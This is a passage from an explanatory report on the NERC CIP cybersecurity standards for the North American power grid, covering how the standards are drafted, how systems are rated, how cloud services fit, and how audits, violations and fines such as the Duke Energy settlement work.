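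The grid's history partly supports this worry. The "reasonable business judgment" clause in the first CIP standards and the word "widespread" in the first physical security standard both allowed companies to do less. But FERC's review, the second layer, is meant to catch such wording, and FERC ordered NERC to remove both.

NERC's refusal to recommend a minimum level of protection for all substations is harder to judge. NERC may well be right that a fence and a camera would not stop a determined attacker. But a universal minimum might have deterred less determined attackers, and it would also have cost NERC's members money. An outsider would need much of the industry's expertise to know which consideration carried more weight.

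Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg's *Beyond regulatory capture* (2018), a study of how the grid's cybersecurity rules developed, argues that regulators and companies produced expertise together that neither had alone as they developed the standards. Talk of capture tends to assume instead that the industry already has the knowledge and that the regulator either obtains it or goes without. The paper's argument is plausible for the grid. Utility engineers understood transformers and relays, but many had little experience of hackers. Computer security specialists had that experience, but their standard advice could disrupt equipment that has to respond immediately. Arguing over drafts of the standards was one way to work out which controls would be safe in a substation.

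This is a good reply to the claim that a regulator should have written the rules alone, because in 2005 no agency had the knowledge to do so. It is a weaker reply to the worry about incentives, because a company that has learned exactly what a control would cost is also better able to argue against it. Its staff may agree that the control would help and still vote against it, because much of the benefit would go to neighbouring companies.

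The voting record suggests that industry interests slow the rules down and sometimes soften them, but don't decide the result on their own. The drafters of CIP-014-4 kept the shorter interval between assessments despite complaints about cost. An extension of CIP-015 won 87 per cent of the weighted vote, though FERC had already settled the main question by demanding the extension. Where FERC left the question open, as with minimum protection for substations, companies kept the looser arrangement.

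### Attempts to speed up drafting

In 2006, before it had certified NERC, FERC accepted that the consensus procedures of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits bodies that write voluntary standards, would be fair and open, but it worried about how long they would take. NERC adopted them anyway. It gave up its ANSI accreditation only in 2023, as part of reforms that also allowed shorter comment periods after the first round and let the board call for new standards on its own initiative. According to NERC, those reforms saved only a modest amount of time.

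In February 2025 the board set up a task force to look for bigger changes. One radical option in its white paper that July would have replaced the ballot with public comment alone, which is roughly how FERC makes its own rules. Another would have given the vote to a standing body with two representatives from each of 11 sectors. Many companies wanted to keep a meaningful ballot and the two-thirds threshold, which they saw as protection against poorly supported standards.

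The board accepted the task force's final recommendations in February 2026. They keep the ballot but move most of the argument to an earlier stage, so that the vote confirms an agreement already reached. A new subcommittee would replace the Standards Committee, and the two customer segments would merge. NERC is also exploring using AI to write a "version zero" of each standard for people to revise. NERC would set priorities twice a year and have a faster route for urgent projects (Mitchell, 2026, *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*).

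NERC has already tried out part of the new approach on standards for large data centres, including those that run AI. The standards address the centres' effect on the grid, from which several have disconnected without warning. They do not cover protecting AI models from theft. NERC started the project in March 2026 and appointed outside specialists, some from the data-centre side, to help the drafters. In July, FERC ordered NERC to file such standards (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). They passed their final ballot by mid-October, and NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The process took about eight months, compared with about three years for CIP-014-4.

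In April, NERC proposed to cover sites that draw at least 20 megawatts and connect at 60 kilovolts or more. The version that passed covers fewer sites, starting at 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC has left critical infrastructure protection for these sites to a possible later phase.

NERC plans to put the wider reforms to its board in spring 2027. Changes to the drafting and voting procedure also need a two-thirds vote of the existing ballot body and then FERC's approval.

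## Which systems are covered and what they must do

The CIP standards apply to only some of a large utility's thousands of computers. At first, each company decided which of its assets were critical. Since 2016, companies have had to rate every covered system as high, medium or low impact under fixed criteria. Most of the detailed requirements apply only to systems rated high or medium.

### When companies chose for themselves

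Under the first version of CIP-002, a company devised its own method of assessing risk and used it to list its "critical assets", such as control centres, substations and power plants. It then listed the computers essential to running them. The other seven standards applied mainly to the computers on that second list, so a company that named no critical assets had to do very little else.

In April 2009 Michael Assante, NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry about the results of NERC's survey for the second half of 2008. Only 31 per cent of the separate companies that responded had named at least one critical asset, and 23 per cent had named at least one critical computer. Among owners and operators of power plants, 29 per cent had named a critical asset, compared with just under 63 per cent of transmission owners.

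These figures are shares of companies, not of the grid's capacity, and many registered companies are small. But Assante suspected companies had left out assets that qualified. Engineers were used to considering the failure of one piece of equipment at a time, which usually has little effect on a well-run grid. An attacker can disable many pieces at once, especially if they share a flaw. He asked companies to start by assuming every asset was critical and then justify each one they removed.

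The standard also gave companies an incentive to list few assets. A company took on costs and exposure to fines for each asset it listed, and could avoid both by leaving the asset out, unless an auditor successfully challenged the company's own method for choosing assets.

### Fixed criteria and three ratings

NERC responded by writing the criteria into the standard. FERC approved a first set in 2012, but version 5, a broader rewrite, replaced it before it took effect. Version 5 came into force on 1 July 2016, more than seven years after Assante's letter.

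A computer now falls under the CIP standards if its failure or misuse could harm the operation of the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. A company cannot exclude a computer because it has a backup. Billing systems and office email usually fall outside, even though an intruder may well start there. The company groups related computers into systems and rates each system by the equipment it can affect:

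- High: systems at the control centres with the widest reach, such as those that oversee a whole region or balance supply and demand for at least 3,000 megawatts of generation.
- Medium: systems at many smaller control centres, including those that run at least 1,500 megawatts of generation, at substations operating at 500 kilovolts or more, and some shared systems at very large power plants.
- Low: every other covered system.

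The drafters based the 1,500-megawatt figure on the largest reserves that grid operators kept to replace a sudden loss of generation. An auditor can check a figure like this without debating the company's judgement. A company can still be surprised when its portfolio grows past the threshold, and POWER's *Understanding NERC Impact Ratings and Compliance Timing for Generation Control Facilities* (2026) warns that the threshold catches generation operators off guard.

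### A 1,600-megawatt plant

Suppose a power plant has four 400-megawatt generating units, which puts its total capacity of 1,600 megawatts above the 1,500-megawatt threshold for a single site. The criterion covers only shared systems that could, within 15 minutes, disrupt units totaling at least 1,500 megawatts, so the plant's capacity alone does not determine the rating.

If one control system runs all four units, it can affect 1,600 megawatts and is rated medium. If each unit has its own control system, each system can affect at most 400 megawatts and is rated low. A system shared by three units can affect 1,200 megawatts and is also rated low.

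The owner must also assess supporting equipment. A system that controls the cooling water for the whole plant and could force all four units to shut down within 15 minutes is rated medium, even if the units are otherwise separate. A fuel-handling system whose failure would take hours to affect output would not meet the test.

Splitting up the controls makes the plant safer in one respect, because a single intrusion can no longer stop 1,600 megawatts. It also releases the owner from most of the CIP requirements. But the four systems may run the same software and have the same flaw, in which case an attacker who can break into one can probably break into all of them. The criterion measures how much equipment one system can reach, which may be less than an attacker can reach. Any numerical cut-off gives companies a reason to stay below it, including the computing-power thresholds proposed for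 AI labs.

### What low-rated systems owe

Most covered systems are low impact, as FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) notes. The main requirements for these systems fit into one attachment to CIP-003. The company must remind staff about security, control physical access, restrict network connections from outside, and check laptops and USB drives for malware before connecting them. It must have an incident response plan and test it at least every 36 months. Since April 2026 it has also had to control suppliers' remote access.

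The 35-day patching rule, the background checks and the password rules do not apply to low-impact systems. A company does not have to keep a list of these systems and only has to identify the sites that contain them.

Lighter rules for small sites are much harder to justify if an attacker disables fifty of them rather than one. An expert consulted for an academic audit of the standards, who had helped write many of them, argued that the tiers help attackers, who can use public information to find sites with fewer obligations and then look for the controls those sites are likely to lack. He wanted the same controls everywhere. That would remove the incentive to aim for a low rating, but would make small utilities pay for protection designed for large control centres.

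NERC chose a smaller change. CIP-003-11, which it submitted in December 2024 and FERC approved in March 2026, adds three controls for low-impact systems reachable from outside networks. Companies will have to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit, and detect malicious traffic going in or out. The previous version required such detection only for suppliers' connections.

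Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that this was not enough. Haddad called it a detection-only approach and argued that an intruder can stay in a network if nobody has to act on an alert. Ravnitzky wanted mandatory response times and separation between networks, so that an intruder at a minor site could not reach a major one. FERC acknowledged that the standard contains no explicit duty to respond unless the incident disrupts a system. It approved the text anyway, pointing out that companies must already have incident response plans. It also encouraged NERC to include recommended response times in future guidance, but guidance is not binding, so this does not resolve the objection.

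### Equipment outside the rules

The statute excludes local distribution, and NERC has turned that exclusion into technical thresholds. The CIP standards apply to the "bulk electric system", which NERC generally defines as starting at 100 kilovolts. The definition covers individual generators above 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 megawatts) and plants above 75 megavolt-amperes. Most solar, wind and battery plants are covered only if the whole plant exceeds 75 megavolt-amperes, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*.

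The smaller wind and solar plants whose owners NERC recently registered must meet some reliability standards, but registration alone does not bring CIP duties. A distribution utility has CIP duties only for a few kinds of equipment that affect the wider grid, such as automatic schemes that can disconnect at least 300 megawatts of customer demand in an emergency. Outside those cases, the security of the computers that switch a neighbourhood's power on and off is left to state regulators and may not be regulated at all.

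This boundary is becoming harder to justify as more generation moves onto local networks. A single rooftop solar panel is too small to affect the bulk power system, but one company may control thousands of panels and batteries through the same software. After its 2025 audits, FERC's staff advised companies to consider such distributed resources when rating their control centres (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*, 2025).

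### Misrated systems in the 2026 audits

A company that rates a system too low may leave out controls the system needs. FERC's staff called identification and rating the foundation of the standards in their 2025 report, in a passage quoted in *FERC emphasizes cyber impact rating compliance* (Beard, 2025). Their next report, published on 13 October 2026, described two ways companies had got this wrong.

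Auditors found solar, wind or battery plants that had finished initial testing and were operating commercially above the threshold before anyone had rated their computers. Some owners had not yet registered with NERC. Others had registered but had not applied the criteria to their new plants.

The cause was a misunderstanding about when the obligations begin. NERC expects the owner of a plant built in phases to register when the capacity in commercial operation crosses the threshold, and to comply fully from the registration date. Several owners had planned to wait until every phase was finished. One operated above the threshold for more than a year before registering.

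Auditors also found that some companies had divided responsibility for control centres in a way that hid the centres' importance. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* describes cases in which either an unregistered parent company or a shared contractor monitored and controlled power plants for several registered operators. Each operator counted only its own plants and rated its systems low, although the plants together were large enough for a medium rating.

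If three operators with 600 megawatts each use the same contractor, an intruder in the contractor's control centre can reach 1,800 megawatts, even though each operator is well below the 1,500-megawatt threshold. Fixed criteria did not prevent this gap, because someone still had to decide which operators' megawatts to add together.

The audits covered only several companies, so they cannot show how common these errors are. The staff found that most of what they examined met the requirements. Companies increasingly use tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot inside networks subject to the CIP standards. The staff found that companies generally kept these tools under control but managed the tools' access in different ways. Ampyx Cyber points out that approving such a tool once may not be enough, since a supplier can add features or change the underlying model without the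 utility asking for it.

### The fourteen standards

Companies with high- and medium-rated systems must meet more than 100 requirements and sub-requirements, according to Energy Central's *What cloud risks does CIP need to address*. The table gives examples from each standard. Some requirements apply only to high-rated systems, or only to medium-rated ones that outside networks can reach.

| Function | Standard | Example of what a company must do |
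|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to protect | CIP-002 | Rate each covered system and review the ratings at least every 15 months |
| Management | CIP-003 | Put a named senior manager in charge and approve security policies |
| People | CIP-004 | Check seven years of criminal history, train staff, and remove a dismissed employee's access within 24 hours |
| Network boundary | CIP-005 | Route remote users through an intermediate computer and require more than a password |
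| Buildings and rooms | CIP-006 | Restrict entry, escort visitors and record who comes in |
| Individual machines | CIP-007 | Close unneeded network ports, handle patches, counter malware, keep logs and manage passwords |
| Incidents | CIP-008 | Report a serious incident within one hour of identifying it as reportable |
| Recovery | CIP-009 | Keep backups and test recovery plans |
| Changes and weaknesses | CIP-010 | Record each system's approved configuration, authorise changes and look for vulnerabilities |
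| Sensitive information | CIP-011 | Protect details of system security and wipe equipment before disposal |
| Links between control centres | CIP-012 | Protect the operating data sent between them |
| Suppliers | CIP-013 | Write and follow a plan for security risks in purchasing |
| Important substations | CIP-014 | Assess the threat of physical attack and prepare a security plan |
| Activity inside networks | CIP-015 | Monitor traffic for signs of an intruder (from October 2028) |

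Many of these duties depend on an accurate record of what a company owns. A utility that has overlooked a computer will not patch it, check its configuration or include it in a recovery plan. Companies must also keep evidence of the work, because an auditor who arrives three years later cannot otherwise tell whether someone checked for patches in a particular month.

### Fixed deadlines and broad objectives

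The patching rule in CIP-007 is a typical prescriptive standard. At least once every 35 days, a company must check its listed sources for new security patches and decide which ones apply to its equipment. It then has 35 days to install each applicable patch, or to write or update a dated plan for reducing the risk another way.

Suppose a supplier releases a patch the day after a company's monthly check. The company can take 34 days to assess it and another 35 to install it, so a known flaw can stay open for almost ten weeks within the rules. If the company writes a mitigation plan, the flaw can stay open longer, which is useful when installing the patch means shutting down part of a substation. The 35-day limits alone do not guarantee prompt patching.

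CIP-007's password rule is similarly specific. Where a password is the only check on a user, it must have at least eight characters of at least three types, such as capitals, digits and symbols. If a device cannot support that, the company must use the longest and most complex password the device allows. Users must change passwords at least every 15 months. An auditor can check this quickly. But eight characters may be too few for some systems, and changing the number means amending a federal standard.

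The same standard has a much more open rule for malware: "Deploy method(s) to deter, detect, or prevent malicious code." A company can choose antivirus software, a list of permitted programs or something else that suits its equipment. Energy Central's *What I am proposing for cloud “regulation”*, an essay by a blogger who has followed the CIP standards for years, describes a hypothetical audit of a company whose only method is to install software updates. The updates stop some malware, but nothing newer than the last update. If the auditor objects, the company can ask where the text requires protection against recent malware, and the auditor has no good answer.

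He proposes changing NERC's procedures so that an auditor can judge whether the company made a good-faith effort to meet the objective. This looks a little like the "reasonable business judgment" clause that FERC ordered NERC to remove in 2008, except that the auditor would make the judgment instead of the company. Companies could still be fined under a rule whose meaning they could not be sure of beforehand.

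CIP-013, which covers suppliers, takes the outcome-based approach throughout. A company must write a plan for identifying and assessing security risks when it buys equipment, software and services for its high- and medium-rated systems. The plan must cover six subjects, including how suppliers will report incidents, disclose vulnerabilities and let customers verify that software is genuine, but the company decides how to address each one.

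The standard does not require a company to obtain particular contract terms or hold it responsible when a supplier breaks its promises. This is fair to small utilities, which cannot dictate terms to a large software company. But auditors mainly check that a plan exists and that staff followed it, so a company can comply while its suppliers remain insecure.

Energy Central estimates that about half of the CIP requirements are prescriptive, but finds that every requirement drafted since version 5 took effect sets an objective instead. NERC also used security objectives in revisions for virtual machines (computers simulated in software), explaining in its *Errata and Supplemental Petition for Approval* that this wording would help companies adopt new technology. FERC approved those revisions in March 2026.

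### Flaws in the text

A company can follow a standard perfectly and still be insecure if the standard is badly written. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, in *Compliance Cautions* (2020), looked for such flaws in three American security standards: the IRS's rules for protecting taxpayer data, the payment card standard PCI DSS, and the 2014 version of CIP-007. They assumed organisations followed every instruction to the letter and did nothing more. All four compliance experts they consulted had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists.

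Six researchers with an average of 14 years' experience shared the work, and at least three read each standard. Each reader independently recorded any passage that could lead to poor security. The readers then compared notes, dropped any problem they did not all agree on, and rated the rest by how likely and how serious the consequences would be.

The researchers found 148 problems and asked the experts to assess 49 of them. An expert could confirm a problem from experience, call it plausible or reject it.

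| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Put to experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer data | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| CIP-007 | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

About half of the problems (76) were procedures that left out steps needed for security. Another 45 could lead directly to a data breach, 24 were ambiguous instructions, and three were controls that nobody could enforce. In CIP-007, 20 of the 21 problems were incomplete procedures, and seven of the 21 involved vague phrases such as "when feasible".

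Stevens and colleagues judged CIP-007 the strongest of the three standards. It had the fewest problems, but it is also by far the shortest. It had about 27 problems per 100 controls, almost the same as the taxpayer-data rules (26) and far more than PCI DSS (5). These rates are only a rough comparison because they depend on how finely each standard divides its rules into controls.

The expert confirmed only one specific CIP problem, that the logs of a break-in may be gone before anyone discovers it. Companies have to keep logs for 90 days, but a skilled intruder can go unnoticed for years. The expert explained that many grid devices have little storage. Owners are also reluctant to add a central log server, because it would be another machine for attackers to target and auditors to inspect. More generally, he confirmed that it is often unclear from the rules who is responsible for a task.

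The researchers' most serious concern was that they could find no requirement to maintain a realistic environment for testing patches. They cited a 2008 software update that shut down a nuclear plant. The expert called seven of the findings plausible but had not seen them cause trouble. He had trouble judging CIP-007 alone because other CIP standards fill some of its gaps. CIP-010, for example, requires companies to test changes to high-rated systems before putting them into use, though not necessarily in a separate test environment.

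The study's main result, that experts confirmed 36 of 49 problems, therefore comes almost entirely from the other two standards. The CIP figures depend on one person, who had helped write many of the standards and may have been inclined to defend them, though he was also better placed than the researchers to know how the standards work together. The study makes a good case that CIP-007 is incomplete when read as a checklist, but it offers little direct evidence of harm on the grid.

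### Why cloud services fit badly

The CIP standards do not prohibit cloud computing, but their definitions are difficult to apply to it. They start from a "programmable electronic device" that a company can identify, put behind a boundary and check. A cloud provider spreads a customer's software across many machines and moves it between them, sometimes between data centres. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* explains that a utility may be unable to find out where its system is running at a given moment, or what physical security protects it.

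For example, patching is harder to audit in the cloud. In its own control room, a utility can list its servers and show when it assessed a patch for each one. A cloud provider patches a changing pool of machines that also serves other customers. It may do this faster and more reliably than the utility would, but it cannot readily produce a record for each device the utility used, so the utility could fail the audit even if its security is good.

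Low-impact control centres can already run in the cloud because most of these requirements don't apply to them. Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*, reports that some small power companies run their control centres this way and are now growing past 1,500 megawatts. At that size, their control centres are rated medium-impact and become subject to rules that a cloud-based centre can hardly meet.

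Security tools raise a similar problem. Suppliers are moving intrusion-detection products to the cloud, and the versions that run on a utility's own machines are becoming more expensive and less capable. Under the CIP definitions, a service that monitors access to a protected network is itself a covered system. Utilities must start monitoring inside their networks in October 2028, and they may be unable to use many of the available products without breaking other CIP rules.

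### The proposed 100-series

In July 2023, grid operators and a renewable energy company asked NERC to deal with the problem. The drafting team first tried to revise the existing standards and add a new one for the cloud, but this required too many changes. In August 2025 it decided to write a parallel set, numbered CIP-102, CIP-103 and so on. Companies could leave existing systems under the current rules, but would have to use the new series for any system with a cloud component. They could also choose it for other systems.

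The new standards would state objectives, such as restricting access to people who need it. For each system, the company would write a security plan explaining how it meets these objectives and which tasks the cloud provider handles. Auditors would check evidence that the company had carried out the plan. For patching, the company might show that the provider fixes serious flaws within an agreed time, instead of producing a record for every server. A separate standard would cover risks specific to the cloud, including where data is stored.

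Folkerth, a member of the drafting team, reports that about 85 companies commented on the proposal and were mostly positive, though many worried about keeping two sets of rules indefinitely. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicts that companies will face more uncertainty about what the rules mean and how to prove compliance. A utility would still need evidence from its cloud provider, so its contract would have to require the provider to keep records and help with audits. A small utility may have trouble getting those terms from one of the world's largest technology companies.

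An Energy Central essay argues that NERC is attempting too much. It estimates that working through 16 cloud risks would take about 27 years if the team needs 250 hours of meetings for each risk and meets for 150 hours a year. It recommends making seven small changes to the current standards, relying on security certifications that the large providers already hold, and leaving new cloud risks to a voluntary group.

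The calculation assumes that one team handles the risks one at a time. In early 2026 NERC gave the project high priority, and the team split into smaller groups and began meeting monthly. By that summer it had released drafts of four of about twelve planned standards, according to the same blogger (Alrich, *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?*). The estimate of twenty-seven years now looks far too long for the drafting, although these drafts had not yet been put to a vote. The smaller set of changes might still help utilities sooner, particularly with the 2028 monitoring deadline.

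NERC aims to finish the project by the end of 2027. FERC would then have to approve the standards, and companies would need time to prepare. HSI's *NERC's Proposed CIP-100 Series* (2026) advises utilities to start reviewing their supplier arrangements now, although the drafts impose no obligations yet.

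## Audits, violations and fines

A utility that installs a security patch three weeks late will most likely find the mistake itself, report it, fix it and pay nothing. The law allows a fine of more than $1.5 million for each day of the delay. Most CIP cases end with little or no fine, though two settlements in 2018 and 2019 were for millions of dollars.

### Who audits, and what they look at

The regional entities carry out most audits. FERC staff also run some CIP audits, which are non-public, according to Troutman Energy Report.

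NERC's rules have long required an audit at least every three years for the organisations that run the grid in real time, such as transmission operators. For other companies, the timing depends on risk. MRO's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement* describes the process at the Midwest Reliability Organization, one of the six regional entities. MRO writes an oversight plan for each company and updates it as the company's risks change. The plan may call for an on-site or remote audit, a spot check of a few requirements, or a self-certification, in which the company reviews its own compliance and submits the result. According to NERC's *Risk-Based Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program (CMEP)*, this tailoring is meant to send staff where the danger to the grid is greatest. A small company with only low-rated systems may therefore go years without a visit.

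An audit is mostly an examination of records. The company first submits lists of its covered systems, devices and authorised staff. Auditors pick a sample from the lists and ask for the supporting documents. For patching, these would include the date of each check for new patches, the decision on each patch, and either an installation log or a mitigation plan. Companies upload the documents to a secure online "evidence locker", because a full set would be useful to an attacker. Auditors also interview staff.

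Companies generally have to keep their evidence for three years. In interviews, Sahin and colleagues heard the complaint that judgements vary between auditors. Refusing to hand over information can itself lead to enforcement, and WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) reports three such cases in the first part of the year.

### One late patch

Suppose a utility decides on 1 March that a new patch applies to a server in a medium-rated control centre. The utility has 35 days, until 5 April, to install the patch or write a plan. A technician overlooks the server and does not install the patch until 28 April, 23 days late.

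The utility may notice the gap in an internal review and send its regional entity a self-report that explains what went wrong and what it has done about it. Otherwise, an auditor may find the late date in a sample. Audits also prompt self-reports, because companies search their own records before an audit. NERC (2019) describes a company, its name redacted, that found ten violations while preparing for a CIP audit and reported them all. Without the audit, it might have found them much later.

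Staff at the regional entity first check that the standard applies to the utility and that the report does not duplicate an earlier one. To assess how much harm the delay could have done, they would then ask whether an outsider could reach the server, whether other controls covered the flaw and whether anyone had exploited it. They grade the risk as minimal, moderate or serious.

That grade largely determines how the case ends. NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program Mid-Year* (2025) report describes formal notices of penalty and two lighter tracks, which FERC approved in 2012 and 2015.

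| Track | Typical case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance exception | Minimal risk | The company fixes the problem and pays no fine |
| Find, fix, track and report | Minimal or moderate risk | The company fixes the problem and pays no fine |
| Spreadsheet notice of penalty | Mostly moderate risk, described briefly in a table | Possible fine, subject to FERC review |
| Full notice of penalty | Serious risk, or a long or repeated failure | Usually a fine and a detailed settlement, subject to FERC review |

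A single late patch on a well-protected server would probably become a compliance exception. The utility would still have to fix the cause, perhaps by correcting the device list the technician used. NERC and FERC staff check a sample of the cases on the two lighter tracks every year, which gives them a chance to catch a regional entity that is too lenient.

The regional entity could propose a penalty if the same mistake affected 200 servers for a year and the utility had done something similar before. The two sides would usually negotiate a settlement that also commits the utility to a list of repairs. A utility that disputes the violation can ask for a hearing instead. In the 2019 case of the ten self-reports, a committee of NERC's board approved the settlement before NERC filed the notice of penalty with FERC. A penalty takes effect after the filing unless FERC decides to review it.

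### How regulators calculate a fine

The calculation of a fine starts from two ratings. NERC assigns each requirement a violation risk factor of lower, medium or high in advance. The violation severity level rates how far the company fell short, as lower, moderate, high or severe. FERC's *Order approving NERC VSLs* (2008) explains that staff look up the two ratings in a table, which gives a range in dollars.

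The patching requirement has a medium risk factor. Installing a patch less than 15 days late is a lower-severity violation, and a delay of 15 to 29 days is moderate. A longer delay is high, and having no patching process is severe. The utility that was 23 days late therefore committed a moderate violation of a medium-risk requirement. In the table that NERC used before it revised its penalty guidelines in 2021, the penalty range for that combination was $4,000 to $100,000. The range for the worst violations of the most important requirements was $20,000 to $1 million.

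Staff normally start at the bottom of the range, according to Certrec's *NERC's Severity-Based Sanctions Guidelines*, though they can start higher if the facts justify it. So if this late patch led to a fine at all, the starting figure under the old table would have been $4,000.

They then adjust the figure for the company's conduct. ReliabilityFirst's *Considerations in Applying Credit in Penalty Assessments for an Entity's Cooperation* (2022) stresses that cooperation can lower a fine and a lack of it can raise one, so a company that obstructs the process may pay more than one that only broke the rule. Earlier violations with a similar cause can also raise the fine or move the case to a more serious track. The guidelines leave regional staff considerable discretion, and the 2021 revision was meant to make their reasoning easier to follow.

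The legal maximum is far above these amounts, at $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* (2026). Agencies normally raise such maximums for inflation every January. They did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had stopped statisticians from producing the October 2025 price data, as OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains.

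At the maximum fine, 23 days of delay would cost $36.4 million, which no regulator would ask for over one server. The maximum matters more in negotiations over long-running failures, where a company has to consider what it might pay if it refused to settle.

### What the violation figures show

Companies break the CIP standards far more often than NERC's other rules. Five CIP standards had more than 800 reported violations in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). The most-reported standard outside CIP, which covers maintaining protective equipment, had 89.

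The three CIP standards with the most violations in the first half of 2025 were CIP-007 on securing individual machines, CIP-010 on configuration changes and CIP-004 on staff access. NERC points out that these standards govern tasks that companies perform very often. A utility that checks 1,000 devices for patches every month makes 12,000 checks a year. Even if it gets 99.9 per cent of them right, it has 12 violations to report. Companies have far fewer chances to violate a rule that they apply once every few years.

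NERC's more detailed figures cover all its standards together. NERC received 863 reports of possible violations in the first half of 2025, and companies found nearly 80 per cent of them through their own checks. Of the cases that NERC and the regional entities finished processing in those six months, less than 10 per cent posed a moderate or serious risk. Some of these went through the find, fix, track and report process, which carries no fine, so the share of violations that end in a fine is probably well below 10 per cent.

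NERC reasonably treats a large number of self-reports as a good sign, because it suggests that companies are looking for their mistakes, but this makes the totals hard to interpret. In the western region, CIP self-reports rose by 50 per cent in four years, with marked increases in patching and physical security violations. The rise could mean that utilities there have become more careless or more honest. WECC lists several influences on such numbers, including stronger internal checks, new versions of the standards and problems shared by related companies.

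NERC has begun assigning a standard code to the cause of each violation. In the first 1,800 cases, more than 40 per cent were caused by weak preventive controls or by missing or poor procedures, which suggests that many violations are organisational failures rather than individual mistakes. Repeat offending looks less common. Over five years, fewer than 16 per cent of the moderate and serious cases involved a history that led regulators to increase the penalty or choose a tougher enforcement track.

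About 80 per cent of the repairs completed over the past five years were finished within six months of the report, though that figure excludes repairs still under way. The paperwork often takes longer. WECC closes 45 per cent of its cases within 180 days. Ward's *MRO Achieves Record Efficiency in Noncompliance Processing; Realignment Set for 2026* reports that MRO's inventory of open cases has fallen 82 per cent in five years and now stands at about one year. Across all the regions, the backlog fell by nearly half in 2025. NERC is also working with FERC on a pilot to close minimal-risk cases faster, which would give staff more time for the few that could threaten the grid.

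### What auditors will look for in 2027

Each year NERC publishes a plan that lists the risks and requirements regional entities should prioritize. The 2027 plan came out on 1 November 2026. It has five priority areas, down from seven, and combines remote connections, suppliers and physical security under the heading of security. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* compares it with the previous year's plan and finds that the headings changed more than the requirements under them.

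The plan keeps patching, remote access, physical protection, configuration changes and the controls for low-impact systems on its list. WECC's review of self-certifications for 2025 found that many companies were weak at overseeing the outside firms with access to low-impact systems. The plan adds the basic requirement for a protected network boundary. It drops CIP-012, which covers the protection of data sent between control centres, but companies must still comply with that standard.

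The plan has new wording on the storage of sensitive grid information in the cloud and on "aggregation of control", the problem of shared control centres that FERC's auditors raised in their 2026 report. Auditors should also look at whether companies review their impact ratings, not only at the ratings themselves.

The other four areas are mostly about keeping the power on, for example in extreme weather. Regional entities can depart from the plan to suit a particular company, and no audit has to cover every item. The plan gives a company a good idea of where to start, but preparing only for the published priorities would be risky.

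### Two large settlements

In February 2018 NERC announced a $2.7 million fine against a utility that later press reports identified as Pacific Gas and Electric, of California. A contractor had copied some of the utility's data onto its own network without permission. More than 30,000 records, including the network addresses and names of servers, were then accessible on the internet without a password for 70 days, and a security researcher found them.

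The exposure caused no blackout, but it gave a potential intruder a partial map of the utility's systems. The utility was liable for the contractor's mistake because the CIP standards made it responsible for protecting the information, even when it outsourced the work.

NERC's next record fine, more than three times as large, was a $10 million settlement filed on 25 January 2019. It covered 127 violations by a group of related companies. *As Cyberattacks Loom, So Does Regulators' Increased Scrutiny of Utilities' Cybersecurity Systems*, by the law firm Steptoe, quotes NERC's finding that the violations "collectively posed a serious risk" to the grid. According to SecurityWeek, NERC classed 13 of the individual violations as serious and the great majority as moderate or medium.

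In the published notice, the companies' names were blacked out. A week later, *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* (Sobczak and Behr, 2019) identified their owner as Duke Energy, citing several industry sources. Duke, based in North Carolina, is one of the largest American power companies. The violations had taken place over four years.

Individual violations could be ordinary. In one, the companies failed to cancel eight people's access to a protected area within 24 hours of their leaving, as CIP-004 requires. A single lapse like this would normally be a minor case, but 127 violations across so many parts of the rules suggested that the companies were not managing their security properly. According to the notice, the causes were weak involvement by management and business units that worked in isolation from each other. The companies had to pay the fine, repair the continuing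 violations and take steps to prevent new ones.

The $10 million fine was small for a company of Duke's size, at about 0.04 per cent of its 2018 revenue of about $24.5 billion. It averaged about $79,000 for each of the 127 violations, which is a twentieth of today's maximum for one violation on one day.

### The dispute over names

NERC and FERC withheld the names of companies that broke CIP standards because a notice of penalty describes security weaknesses, and an attacker who knew the company's name could look for them. Sobczak and Behr reported that in Duke's case, regulators also worried that the company would discover more gaps while it overhauled its security.

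The most persistent critic was Michael Mabee, a campaigner on grid security. Mabee (2019) argued in *Duke Energy Notice of Penalty Docket Shut Down!* that people have a right to know which companies put them in danger and whether the government's system for protecting them works. He wrote this in August, after the official case had closed without naming the company.

Mabee also argued that secrecy protects repeat offenders. In *Duke Redux*, he compared the 2019 notice with violations by Duke from 2010 and found some of the same failures, though he conceded that they may have happened at different sites. Regulators can still punish repeat violations, because they can consider a company's history without publishing it. But investors, state regulators and members of Congress cannot ask a company why it keeps making the same mistake if they don't know that it has.

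Mabee and others filed freedom-of-information requests for the names in older cases. FERC considered the cases one by one, and in 2021 it was still working through a 2019 request. FERC's *Thirty First Determination Letter* (2021) enclosed an old notice covering 51 violations.

In August 2019, the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed a compromise. Each notice would have a public cover letter naming the company, the standards it had broken and the size of the fine, which would have let the public compare companies. The details of the violation would stay confidential. Many utilities objected that even a name and a standard could help an attacker choose a target.

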